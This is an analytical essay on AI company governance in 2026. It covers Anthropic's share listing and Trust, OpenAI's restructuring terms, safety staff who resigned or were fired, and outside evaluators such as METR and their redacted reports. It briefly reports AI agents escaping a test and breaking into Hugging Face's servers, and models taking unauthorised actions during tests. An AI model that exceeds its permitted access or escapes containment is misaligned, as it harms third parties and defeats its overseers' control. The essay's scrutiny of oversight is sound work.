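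One of the measures that replaced the pledge limits the use of the replacement argument. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, explains that the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether Anthropic's risk assessments and plans are adequate. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' systems already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. How much protection this provides depends on how independent the Trust is.

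### What the flotation tells investors

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. The sale raised $81.3 billion, and the company raised another $26 billion privately, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people it affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing American companies make before selling shares to the public, gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

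Anthropic warned prospective investors in its S-1 filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its ability to measure whether its models are aligned might decline (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also told them that safety assessments might lead it to delay or withhold a model. Mowshowitz thought the filing still played down the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. He also concluded from it that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did.

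Shareholders can do little about either. The seven founders jointly control a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). According to the filing, public investors "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter", so they cannot vote to weaken or strengthen Anthropic's safety work. Broccardo and colleagues' case for voting rather than selling therefore doesn't help responsible investors in Anthropic, who can only sell.

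Anthropic's spending commitments can still put it under financial pressure. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion and its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, so the commitments equal about 12 years of revenue at that rate. Anthropic had $131 billion in hand, so it could survive a delayed release, but a long pause would put its planned growth at risk. Sharma suggests that boards calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before approving a launch, since a company that has not set money aside for a pause may be unable to afford one.

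The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to resist this pressure. It has five seats for trustees with no financial stake in the company. They include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. Anthropic describes the Trust as generally able to elect a majority of the board, but Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, gives the details:

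- The Trust elects three of the seven directors.
- Other shareholders elect three, and the founders have most of those votes.
- The Trust nominates the seventh, but a board committee that the founders are expected to control must agree to the appointment or removal.

If the Trust and the founders disagreed, the Trust could be sure of replacing only three of the seven directors. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that the Trust cannot make the company's everyday decisions and might be unable to remove a majority of the board. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that its members look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

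Outsiders would struggle to enforce the Trust's terms. Sharma found that shareholders can do so only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and keep them throughout the lawsuit. In a company of this size, that would take tens of billions of dollars. The structure stops impatient shareholders from rushing the founders, but it offers much less protection if the founders themselves want to rush.

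### What OpenAI's investors and two states obtained

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of its business. SoftBank, which was leading a large funding round, had reserved the right to invest much less if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft kept rights to OpenAI's research methods until 2030 or the verified arrival of artificial general intelligence, whichever came first. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud computing from Microsoft. Investor pressure is easier to document for OpenAI than for Anthropic because some of it was written into contracts.

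OpenAI also had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity". Jennings began her review in October 2024. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) records that OpenAI dropped its plan to remove the nonprofit after she and Bonta pressed it to. They secured conditions before deciding, in October 2025, not to object to the final version.

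California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the terms that OpenAI signed. They are stricter on paper than Anthropic's:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The Trust chooses three of seven and nominates a fourth | The nonprofit's board appoints all of them |
| What directors weigh on safety questions | Shareholders' money, people affected and the public benefit | Only the mission |
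| Who can stop a release | Mainly the chief executive and the scaling officer | Also the nonprofit's safety committee, even when the company's risk limits would allow release |
| Which outsiders can enforce the terms | Shareholders with 10% of the relevant votes | California's attorney general, in court |

OpenAI thus has stronger written rules than Anthropic, despite its weaker record of refusing the Pentagon. The most likely reason is that OpenAI had started as a nonprofit and needed the attorneys general not to object, whereas no official had similar power over Anthropic. Jennings and Bonta could refuse without losing much themselves, which few safety organisations can do.

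But the rules have gaps. Only two of the nonprofit's directors must stay off the company's board, so most can serve on both. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control or mission, but the agreement gives the state no explicit veto. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

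The nonprofit's board had tried to use its power once, when it dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Employees revolted and investors applied pressure. He returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The board's legal authority was never in doubt, but it could not run a company whose staff were ready to leave. The terms that Jennings and Bonta won do not remove that weakness, and Anthropic's Trust could face the same threat if it dismissed a popular founder.

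### Refusing a paying customer

Commercial customers have less power over an AI company than the Pentagon does, but there are more of them, and they can go to a rival. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models once answered almost any question but now answer much more cautiously. She wondered whether the companies would rethink that caution as competition grew from open Chinese models that are likely to give people whatever answers they want.

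In January 2024, OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy but kept a ban on developing weapons. The change opened a market, so commercial interest is a plausible explanation. It is also plausible that OpenAI sincerely believed some military work is harmless.

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies that were majority-owned from China and other countries where it does not offer Claude. In his public refusal of the Pentagon's terms, Amodei wrote that cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party had cost several hundred million dollars in revenue. That was a real sacrifice, though it also kept Claude away from potential competitors. The September decision came about two months after Amodei had told staff that Anthropic would seek money from the Gulf. He could distinguish the two cases, because a Chinese customer gets to use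 the technology and a Gulf investor gets only a return. But both benefit, and the principle he had called too difficult to run a business on was about who benefits.

Refusing one customer's demand can also lose a company business from customers who would never have made that demand. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors that the Pentagon dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the courts ruled, and that customers might delay purchases, buy nothing or demand extra protection in their contracts. A business that builds its products on Claude cares whether a dispute between its supplier and the government could interrupt its service, even if it doesn't care about autonomous weapons.

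## Safety staff who stay, protest or resign

An employee who thinks their AI company is taking reckless risks can stay and try to reduce them, protest while keeping the job, or resign. AI safety researchers had argued for years about which option does the most good before events in 2026 tested some of their claims.

### Ten people on the inside

In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris (2025) imagines a company that is rushing to build powerful AI. It talks about risk now and then but doesn't take seriously the danger that its models might work against it. Shlegeris, who works at the research group Redwood, thinks the ten employees who do take it seriously could gather evidence of the danger, install safeguards, and do research towards a model that people could trust. They have little influence, so the company must find it easier to leave them alone than to fire them, and their safeguards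 must take few resources and stay out of other teams' way. He thinks they could still reduce the risk substantially, especially if people outside the company did research that the ten could apply.

In the discussion below the essay, Shlegeris says he usually advises people against leaving a company that has very few safety staff. He makes an exception for Anthropic because many others there would try to install reasonable safeguards, so one more person adds less. His argument for staying is therefore strongest at the most careless companies, where people worried about safety may also find it least pleasant to work.

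Other commenters thought he was too hopeful about what ten people could get. Shlegeris sometimes imagines them with 3% of the company's computing, though they would be only 1% of the research staff at a company with 1,000 researchers. A commenter with experience at Google guessed 0.3%, because the company would value their work less than its other research. This commenter thought they could still do useful safety work with that much, but that almost every useful safeguard would disturb some of their colleagues' work. Another recalled that OpenAI broke its promise to give 20% of its computing to its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI more capable than people.

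Shlegeris also defends working with companies on small changes. *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (Shlegeris, 2025) argues that people who do this keep better judgement than campaigners for radical restrictions, because company researchers notice bad arguments that the general public often misses. This argument supports talking to AI companies more than joining one. Shlegeris works outside them, and concedes that working inside "carries substantial risks for your epistemics", or ability to form accurate beliefs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development, replied that moderates tend to be people who believe whatever sounds moderate. His example was a 2021 forecast, popular among moderates, that put human-level AI around 2050.

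### The case against joining

Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, argues that even safety researchers do more harm than good at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, for these reasons:

- Safety methods cannot catch up with systems whose parts interact in more and more complicated ways.
- Safety research helps companies make more useful products, and can give other researchers ideas for more capable models.
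- Competition changes what companies ask their staff to do, and long hours among similarly paid colleagues weaken people's judgement.
- A safety team makes the company look responsible to recruits, politicians and customers.

The last of these is the charge of laundering harm. One commenter answered with the replacement argument, that if a careful person turns the job down, someone less skilled and less worried will take it, and the company will look almost as responsible as before. Ellen replied that this treats the choice as an individual one. If 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, stopped recommending jobs at these companies, a whole community would hear that the companies had not kept their side of the bargain. Ellen would rather the companies hired less talented people who looked less respectable. A staff member at 80,000 Hours disagreed, and said that working at a lab, even outside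 safety, could be the best step for some readers.

Shlegeris and Ellen disagree partly about facts:

| Question | What the case for staying needs | What the case against needs |
|---|---|---|
| What can a small team change? | Cheap safeguards greatly reduce the risk | Safeguards cannot keep up with the models |
| Who replaces a person who leaves? | Nobody as careful | Someone whose presence reassures the public less |
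| What does the company gain? | Little that makes it more dangerous | Better products and a better reputation |
| How well do insiders judge their own effect? | Well enough to notice when staying no longer helps | Badly |

Public events provide more evidence about how companies respond to dissent and how insiders' judgement changes than about the first question, because a safeguard that prevents an accident may leave nothing for outsiders to see.

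### Departures before September 2026

Jan Leike, who had helped lead the superalignment team, left OpenAI in May 2024 and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". A commenter on *Ten people on the inside* counted about six people who criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left, but others disputed their reasons. One former employee wrote that distrust of OpenAI's leadership, but not bad safety policies, had been a significant factor in leaving. Shlegeris had talked to many people who left AI companies over a lack of caution. He thought most had found the work very unpleasant and expected to do better research elsewhere, and that most had not directly criticised their old employers. The number of departures is therefore a poor measure of protest.

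More safety researchers left in February 2026, including Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported on 16 February that researchers responsible for safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly quit within the past week. Eight days later, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development. It had probably decided to do so before the resignations, but they did not change the decision.

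### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that both were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that could improve itself. He worked not on a safety team but on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of data.

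Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not fully taken in what was at stake. Anthropic's staff understood the danger, he wrote, but kept racing because they believed that nobody else would act responsibly. paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, a blog post that quotes much of the thread, adds that Coxon accused executives of sounding calm in the press while expressing fear in private. He thought the solution might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. He was leaving the industry altogether.

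Coxon knew OpenAI much better than Anthropic. paddo cites a report that he had joined Anthropic only in July, so he had been there for ten weeks at most. His description of its culture might have carried little weight if people with longer experience had not supported it.

Several employees spoke publicly within about a day of Coxon's thread. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals, and that the most senior employees were the most worried. Joe Benton, another Anthropic researcher, also called Coxon's account broadly accurate. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution".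 According to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026), Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, had written a few hours before Coxon's thread that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast.

By 13 September Coxon's first post had 169 million views, compared with about 6 million for Leike's in 2024 and 1 million for Sharma's in February. paddo attributes the difference to the replies, since safety researchers had been resigning with the same warning for two years. Planning also helped, as The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he posted. The replies still mattered, because a company cannot easily dismiss a departing employee as disgruntled when its own head of alignment research agrees with him. Hubinger and Marks made Coxon's exit more effective by agreeing with him while still at the company, and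 his exit helped draw attention to their agreement, an interaction that arguments about whether one person should stay or leave tend to overlook.

Hubinger's reply also counts against Ellen's fourth point. A safety researcher who tells the public that his employer has no plan for controlling very capable AI does not make the company look safe. He could still make it look honest, and people might then trust it more than its conduct justifies.

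On 12 September, Amodei published an essay on pacing AI development. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." They agreed about the danger but not the remedy, since Amodei had written that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, accuses Amodei of avoiding the question when asked directly whether AI could kill everyone, and of saying instead that Coxon had not been concerned mainly with Anthropic. Coxon rejected that description almost immediately. He had already told the BBC that staff still inside the companies were frightened, according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026).

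Anthropic's conduct afterwards was mixed. METR judged in November that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. But by the start of December, Anthropic had delayed its next large pretraining run and moved a substantial number of researchers from improving models to safety. Coxon's resignation may have contributed to the delay, but Anthropic had other reasons to be cautious. In July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's own models had also taken unauthorised actions during tests.

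### The petition and the missing survey

Employees had already protested together that summer. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short public statement, warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that each company was under pressure not to slow down alone. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately set the pace of that research. When it launched on 28 July, the statement had 1,134 signatures from staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The total later passed 1,300.

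The statement asked nothing of the signatories' employers and did not call for an immediate slowdown. Leaders such as Pachocki and Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, signed it, so signing was probably not a great risk for a junior researcher. The statement is therefore better evidence of widespread concern than of employees' power to make a company do something it opposed.

It also can't replace a survey, because people who didn't sign may have disagreed, feared the consequences or never seen it. Nobody appears to have published a survey of staff at the leading AI companies that reports its sample and response rate. Nolan compares Hubinger's estimate with a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, in which the typical machine-learning researcher put a 5% chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad. The figure was 10% when the question was about losing control of advanced AI.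 But that survey was four years old and covered researchers in general. A proper survey of company staff could test Marks's claim that worry increases with seniority, and could show how many staff say they have kept quiet about a concern.

### Why companies listen to researchers

Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, gives more direct evidence of staff influence. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, cancelled plans to give another $25 million to a political group that favours the AI industry, after some researchers openly criticised it. OpenAI also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. Employees say they helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. After Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, its researchers complicated the company's efforts to reach a deal.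 Curi suggests that AI companies now need their top scientists to accept any agreement they make with the government or each other.

She attributes this power to how few people can do the research that improves the best models. In 2025, companies competing for the most sought-after researchers offered pay worth hundreds of millions of dollars. An investor in OpenAI told her that chief executives could keep such people only by taking safety seriously and accepting regulation.

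The earlier model of leverage shows how a small risk of resignations could be enough. Suppose that the political group's work was worth $25 million to OpenAI, and that five critics of the donation were each worth $100 million more to the company than their replacements. Losing all five would cost $500 million, so OpenAI would gain by dropping the donation if it saw more than a 5% chance of that happening:

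`$25 million < p × $500 million, so p > 0.05`

This leverage belongs mainly to people who make models more capable. A safety specialist whose work brings in no revenue may have little of it unless colleagues such as Coxon share their concerns. Researchers who are hard to replace also don't always use their leverage for safety. In 2023, OpenAI's employees used theirs to get Altman reinstated.

Their leverage may not last either. One commenter on *Ten people on the inside* suggested that automation could let a company do its most important work with a tiny, trusted group. If AI can do most AI research, a company will lose less when a researcher resigns. Automated AI research, which the petition's signatories most wanted to control, could therefore take away their leverage.

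People close to the companies gave Curi another explanation. They said that executives were responding to a political backlash and to safety incidents, and wanted to shape regulation because they saw some of it as inevitable. An OpenAI spokesperson welcomed internal debate but said that the company based its policies on what it saw in its own technology. These explanations can all be partly true. Pressure from employees and a public backlash would both lead a company to support the California bill, so it is impossible to tell from that support alone which mattered more.

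A better test would be to look at demands that matter to safety researchers but that voters would never notice, such as more computing power for safety work. If companies often conceded such demands, public opinion could not be the reason. Another test would be to compare companies that faced the same backlash but whose staff differed in how openly they protested.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

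The Wall Street Journal reported on Thursday 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). Curi mentioned the firings the next morning. Chan's Associated Press report, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), appeared on 9 October, after the three had published a letter disputing OpenAI's account. The firings therefore happened no later than 1 October, and OpenAI replied publicly on 9 October.

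OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers it fired, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what the information was.

The researchers gave a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI gave him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term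 interests.

Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule for the sake of safety. Outsiders cannot judge how serious any breach was without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. The researchers' account would be more convincing if OpenAI had usually warned, rather than dismissed, people for similar breaches that had nothing to do with safety.

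The researchers also feared that OpenAI's internal and external statements about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. Even if OpenAI was right about the breach, a colleague who doesn't know exactly what the three did wrong cannot tell which conversations are safe, and may avoid them all. In Demerara, John Smith was similarly afraid to warn of a rebellion because the Fiscal had demanded names over a minor report.

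Evidence of a chilling effect is hard to find, because people who are afraid to speak are unlikely to announce it. Not all staff at OpenAI and Anthropic went quiet. *The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh 2026) summarises an Axios report of 24 November, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at both companies no longer thought their most capable internal models were safe to release. Those sources were unnamed, whereas Hubinger and Marks had used their own names in September. But people often speak anonymously about unreleased products, so the anonymity doesn't show that the dismissals had frightened them. A monthly count of the safety concerns that OpenAI's staff raised before and after October would be better evidence, and the company could publish one without revealing what the concerns were.

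### What Shaya Zarkesh saw after leaving

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 and rose to lead a team that built tools for its researchers. He resigned about three months before publishing an open letter, *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), in late November 2026. In it, he says he left partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it.

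The letter describes a motive for bias within Anthropic. The company justifies building more powerful models partly by saying that it cannot trust its rivals to lead, so the better its staff think of those rivals, the harder it is to defend their own work. The arithmetic of the replacement argument supports this point. If rivals' work is twice as dangerous as Anthropic's, a pause by Anthropic makes things worse only if they take over more than half of the work it gives up. If their work is only 10% more dangerous, they would have to take over more than 91% (1 ÷ 1.1). Employees who want to believe that their work does good therefore have a reason to think badly of OpenAI.

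Zarkesh had doubts about Anthropic while he was there, but writes that he "didn't fully appreciate the extent" of his own motivated reasoning until he left. The advisers in the experiments by Moore and colleagues also knew that their role had affected their judgement, but greatly underestimated how much. Zarkesh's account weakens the case for staying, which depends on insiders noticing when they have stopped doing good.

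Zarkesh describes a gradual change in Anthropic's strategy. The company was at first unsure whether to work on making models more capable. It later decided to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to favour pushing towards AI that improves itself. He thinks the wish to stay ahead made each compromise easier to justify.

Zarkesh's letter is one person's recollection, and leaving can bias people too. Someone who has given up a job has a reason to conclude that it was harmful. After leaving, he also spent three months talking to people at other labs, safety researchers and journalists, who may have influenced him as his old colleagues had. But he praises Anthropic's safety research, its work on regulation and its costly decisions to delay training and admit outside evaluators, and he thinks the company could still do a great deal of good.

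He says rivals may deserve more trust, and cites OpenAI's decision to publish closely guarded measurements of how well its models predict text. Companies might use such figures to agree on a pace of development. He concedes that OpenAI may favour this method because it would suit the company's competitive position.

IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), a Chinese news report on the letter, says Zarkesh compared Anthropic's culture to a hive mind while he worked there. It says he now urges his former colleagues to talk more to people elsewhere in the industry. He does not tell everyone to resign, and these conversations would let employees check their view of rivals without giving up their access. But employees would need to know what their employer allows them to say, and Korbak and OpenAI disagree about that.

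## Outside evaluators and the terms of their access

Tomek Korbak and OpenAI disagree about what he was free to tell METR. METR's freedom to speak depends on the terms it agrees with each company, and those terms changed during 2026.

| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors | Government institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | Anthropic | OpenAI | The government, but a company can decline |
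| Who pays | METR takes no cash, only free use of models | METR takes no cash; Goodfire's role resembles contract work | Taxpayers |
| What they see | Employee-like access | A scope agreed with each assessor | Models before release |
| Who controls publication | Anthropic can redact but not veto | OpenAI can redact and ask for delays | Companies often summarise the results themselves |
| Who can end it | Anthropic | OpenAI | Either side |

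In its October announcement, Anthropic said that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. Anthropic gave six METR staff employee-like access. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish.

METR accepts tokens, the units in which AI companies sell access to their models. Gyges argues that these are worth millions of dollars and that refusing cash therefore does not make METR independent. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's recent funding through a RAND programme to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof. Such ties might disqualify a financial auditor, though they do not show that METR changed a conclusion.

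OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire let each assessor publish independently, within limits. The company's right to ask for a delay could matter as much as its right to redact, because a warning about a model is much less useful once the model has been released.

### Government testers and the accord's auditors

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for the British government. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department. In 2024, under an earlier name, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before and after release.

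These testers depend on companies for access to models, though not for money. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to AISI, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). Some people in Britain feared that only the US government would get to review the most advanced models. In December the Foreign Office told Parliament, in the written exchange *USA* (Reed and Elmore, 2026), that AISI "continues to test the world's most capable models" before deployment. The Foreign Office did not say in that answer which models AISI had tested, or whether any company had refused.

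Companies also influence what the public learns from government tests. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside testers, including the British and American institutes, early and near-final versions of its o3 model. It reported their findings in its own documents "where possible and relevant", which leaves OpenAI to judge what is relevant.

The auditors required under the White House accord will probably depend on companies too. If each company picks and pays its own auditor, this will repeat the arrangement that Duflo and colleagues removed in Gujarat. Companies are also due to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards for internal controls arrive, so they will choose auditors before knowing exactly which controls are required.

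In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues that even a fully independent auditor would lack a standard to audit against. She says there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make claims precise enough to check. Unlike an accountant, who can compare a balance sheet with a rulebook, an AI evaluator has to help write the rules. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish their evidence so that other researchers can argue about it, which they can't do if it is redacted.

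### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's report of 5 November 2026 is the best available test of how these terms work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how a small METR team, equivalent to two or three full-time employees, studied Anthropic from the inside between 12 August and 29 October. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on test scores, computing, staffing and the use of AI.

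Most of this work took place before Anthropic announced employee-like access on 15 October. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. A later assessment might therefore find out more.

METR's main published measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on it 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR settled on about 2, but said it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

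METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but less sure how much was due to AI and how much to other factors.

Much depends on that guess. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the fact that progress comes from both computing and better methods. If computing grew no faster than before, methods must have improved perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. If these matter equally, AI must have multiplied the researchers' labour by the square of that figure:

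`2² to 3² = 4 to 9`

Cotra raises her estimate to about 10, because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12. But the calculation assumes that AI caused the acceleration, and Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for believing this. Cotra had not seen them either, since she had not worked on the assessment.

### What Anthropic redacted

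Anthropic removed evidence from METR's report, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR quotes Anthropic as saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

This is a serious reason, because a report warning about rapid progress could make the danger worse if rivals learned from it how to achieve that progress. But the same information is commercially valuable, so a company that only wanted to protect its lead could give the same explanation. Outsiders cannot tell which motive mattered more without seeing the material.

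METR published a table of the kinds of evidence it had seen but could not describe. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but cannot check whether it supports METR's conclusion. News reports also simplified that conclusion. AP (2026) began its story by saying Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR had limited its claim to well-specified tasks.

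Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report on 27 November. Anthropic refused on 4 December. In its reply, White's *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify, which it called "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

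Byrne replied the same day with a letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that the danger of helping competitors might justify keeping the evidence from the public, but not from a committee that would keep it private. Anthropic could reply that every extra reader makes a leak more likely. But it could reduce that risk by letting a few people read the report on its premises, and whether it agreed to do so would be a reasonable test of whether its aim is really to keep the evidence from rivals.

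### How METR published its criticism

On the day it released the assessment, METR also criticised part of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less definite in the private version, which METR had read. Brinsa quotes Anthropic's statement there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", though Anthropic also thought its central estimate, just below two, was more likely too high than too low.

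Anthropic's safety policy set an early warning threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress, if AI was plausibly the cause. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

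METR found the discrepancy between the two versions only because Anthropic had given it the private report, and Anthropic then let it publish the resulting criticism. On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, basing this judgment on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. METR's criticism may have encouraged this, but Anthropic had already said in its S-1 filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

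METR had criticised Anthropic before. In May METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that automated research posed very little risk. The report relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic planned to correct the report, so METR wrote a second review of the expected changes. It published both reviews and recommended the original review, so that readers could still see the mistake after the correction.

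These episodes are good evidence that METR can disagree with Anthropic in public. But in both reviews METR agreed that the risk from the models was low. It criticised the argument in May and the reported pace of progress in November, and neither criticism required Anthropic to withdraw a model. METR may have been right both times, but these disagreements don't show what would happen if it concluded that a profitable model was too dangerous to use.

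A company's formal rights are also a poor guide to how much it will cut. On 20 October, METR published another review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole text. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Two weeks later, Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence from the acceleration report. The difference is probably due to subject matter. The October review relied only on a risk report that Anthropic had already written, while the November report examined how fast the company was moving and why.

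A company can also control what an evaluator investigates. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped the check halfway through. METR disclosed this, so readers know that the question went unanswered. An answer would have helped them judge whether Anthropic's spending matched its warnings.

METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a role with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Such disclosures let readers allow for possible bias, though the advisers Moore and colleagues studied underestimated their own bias.

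METR therefore appears independent in its conclusions but not in its choice of evidence and questions. If an evaluator can publish any verdict but not the reasons for it, readers have to take the verdict on trust, and the evaluator can earn that trust only slowly, as later events show whether it was right.

### Two earlier disputes about lending a name

Outsiders had argued about similar arrangements before anyone embedded evaluators in AI companies. The Partnership on AI, founded by Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft in 2016, brought companies together with universities and campaign groups. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, resigned in October 2020. In its resignation letter, it said it had not found that the Partnership changed its member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically. It also said the role of groups like itself was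 shrinking.

The Partnership describes itself as a place where different groups can develop shared recommendations, not as a trade group or an advocacy organisation. On that view, Access Now was judging it by a standard it had never promised to meet. But a company could still gain respectability from sitting beside Access Now. Access Now was free to end that benefit by leaving, because its main work did not depend on the Partnership. By resigning, it told the public what one insider thought, but this isn't evidence that the companies changed their behaviour.

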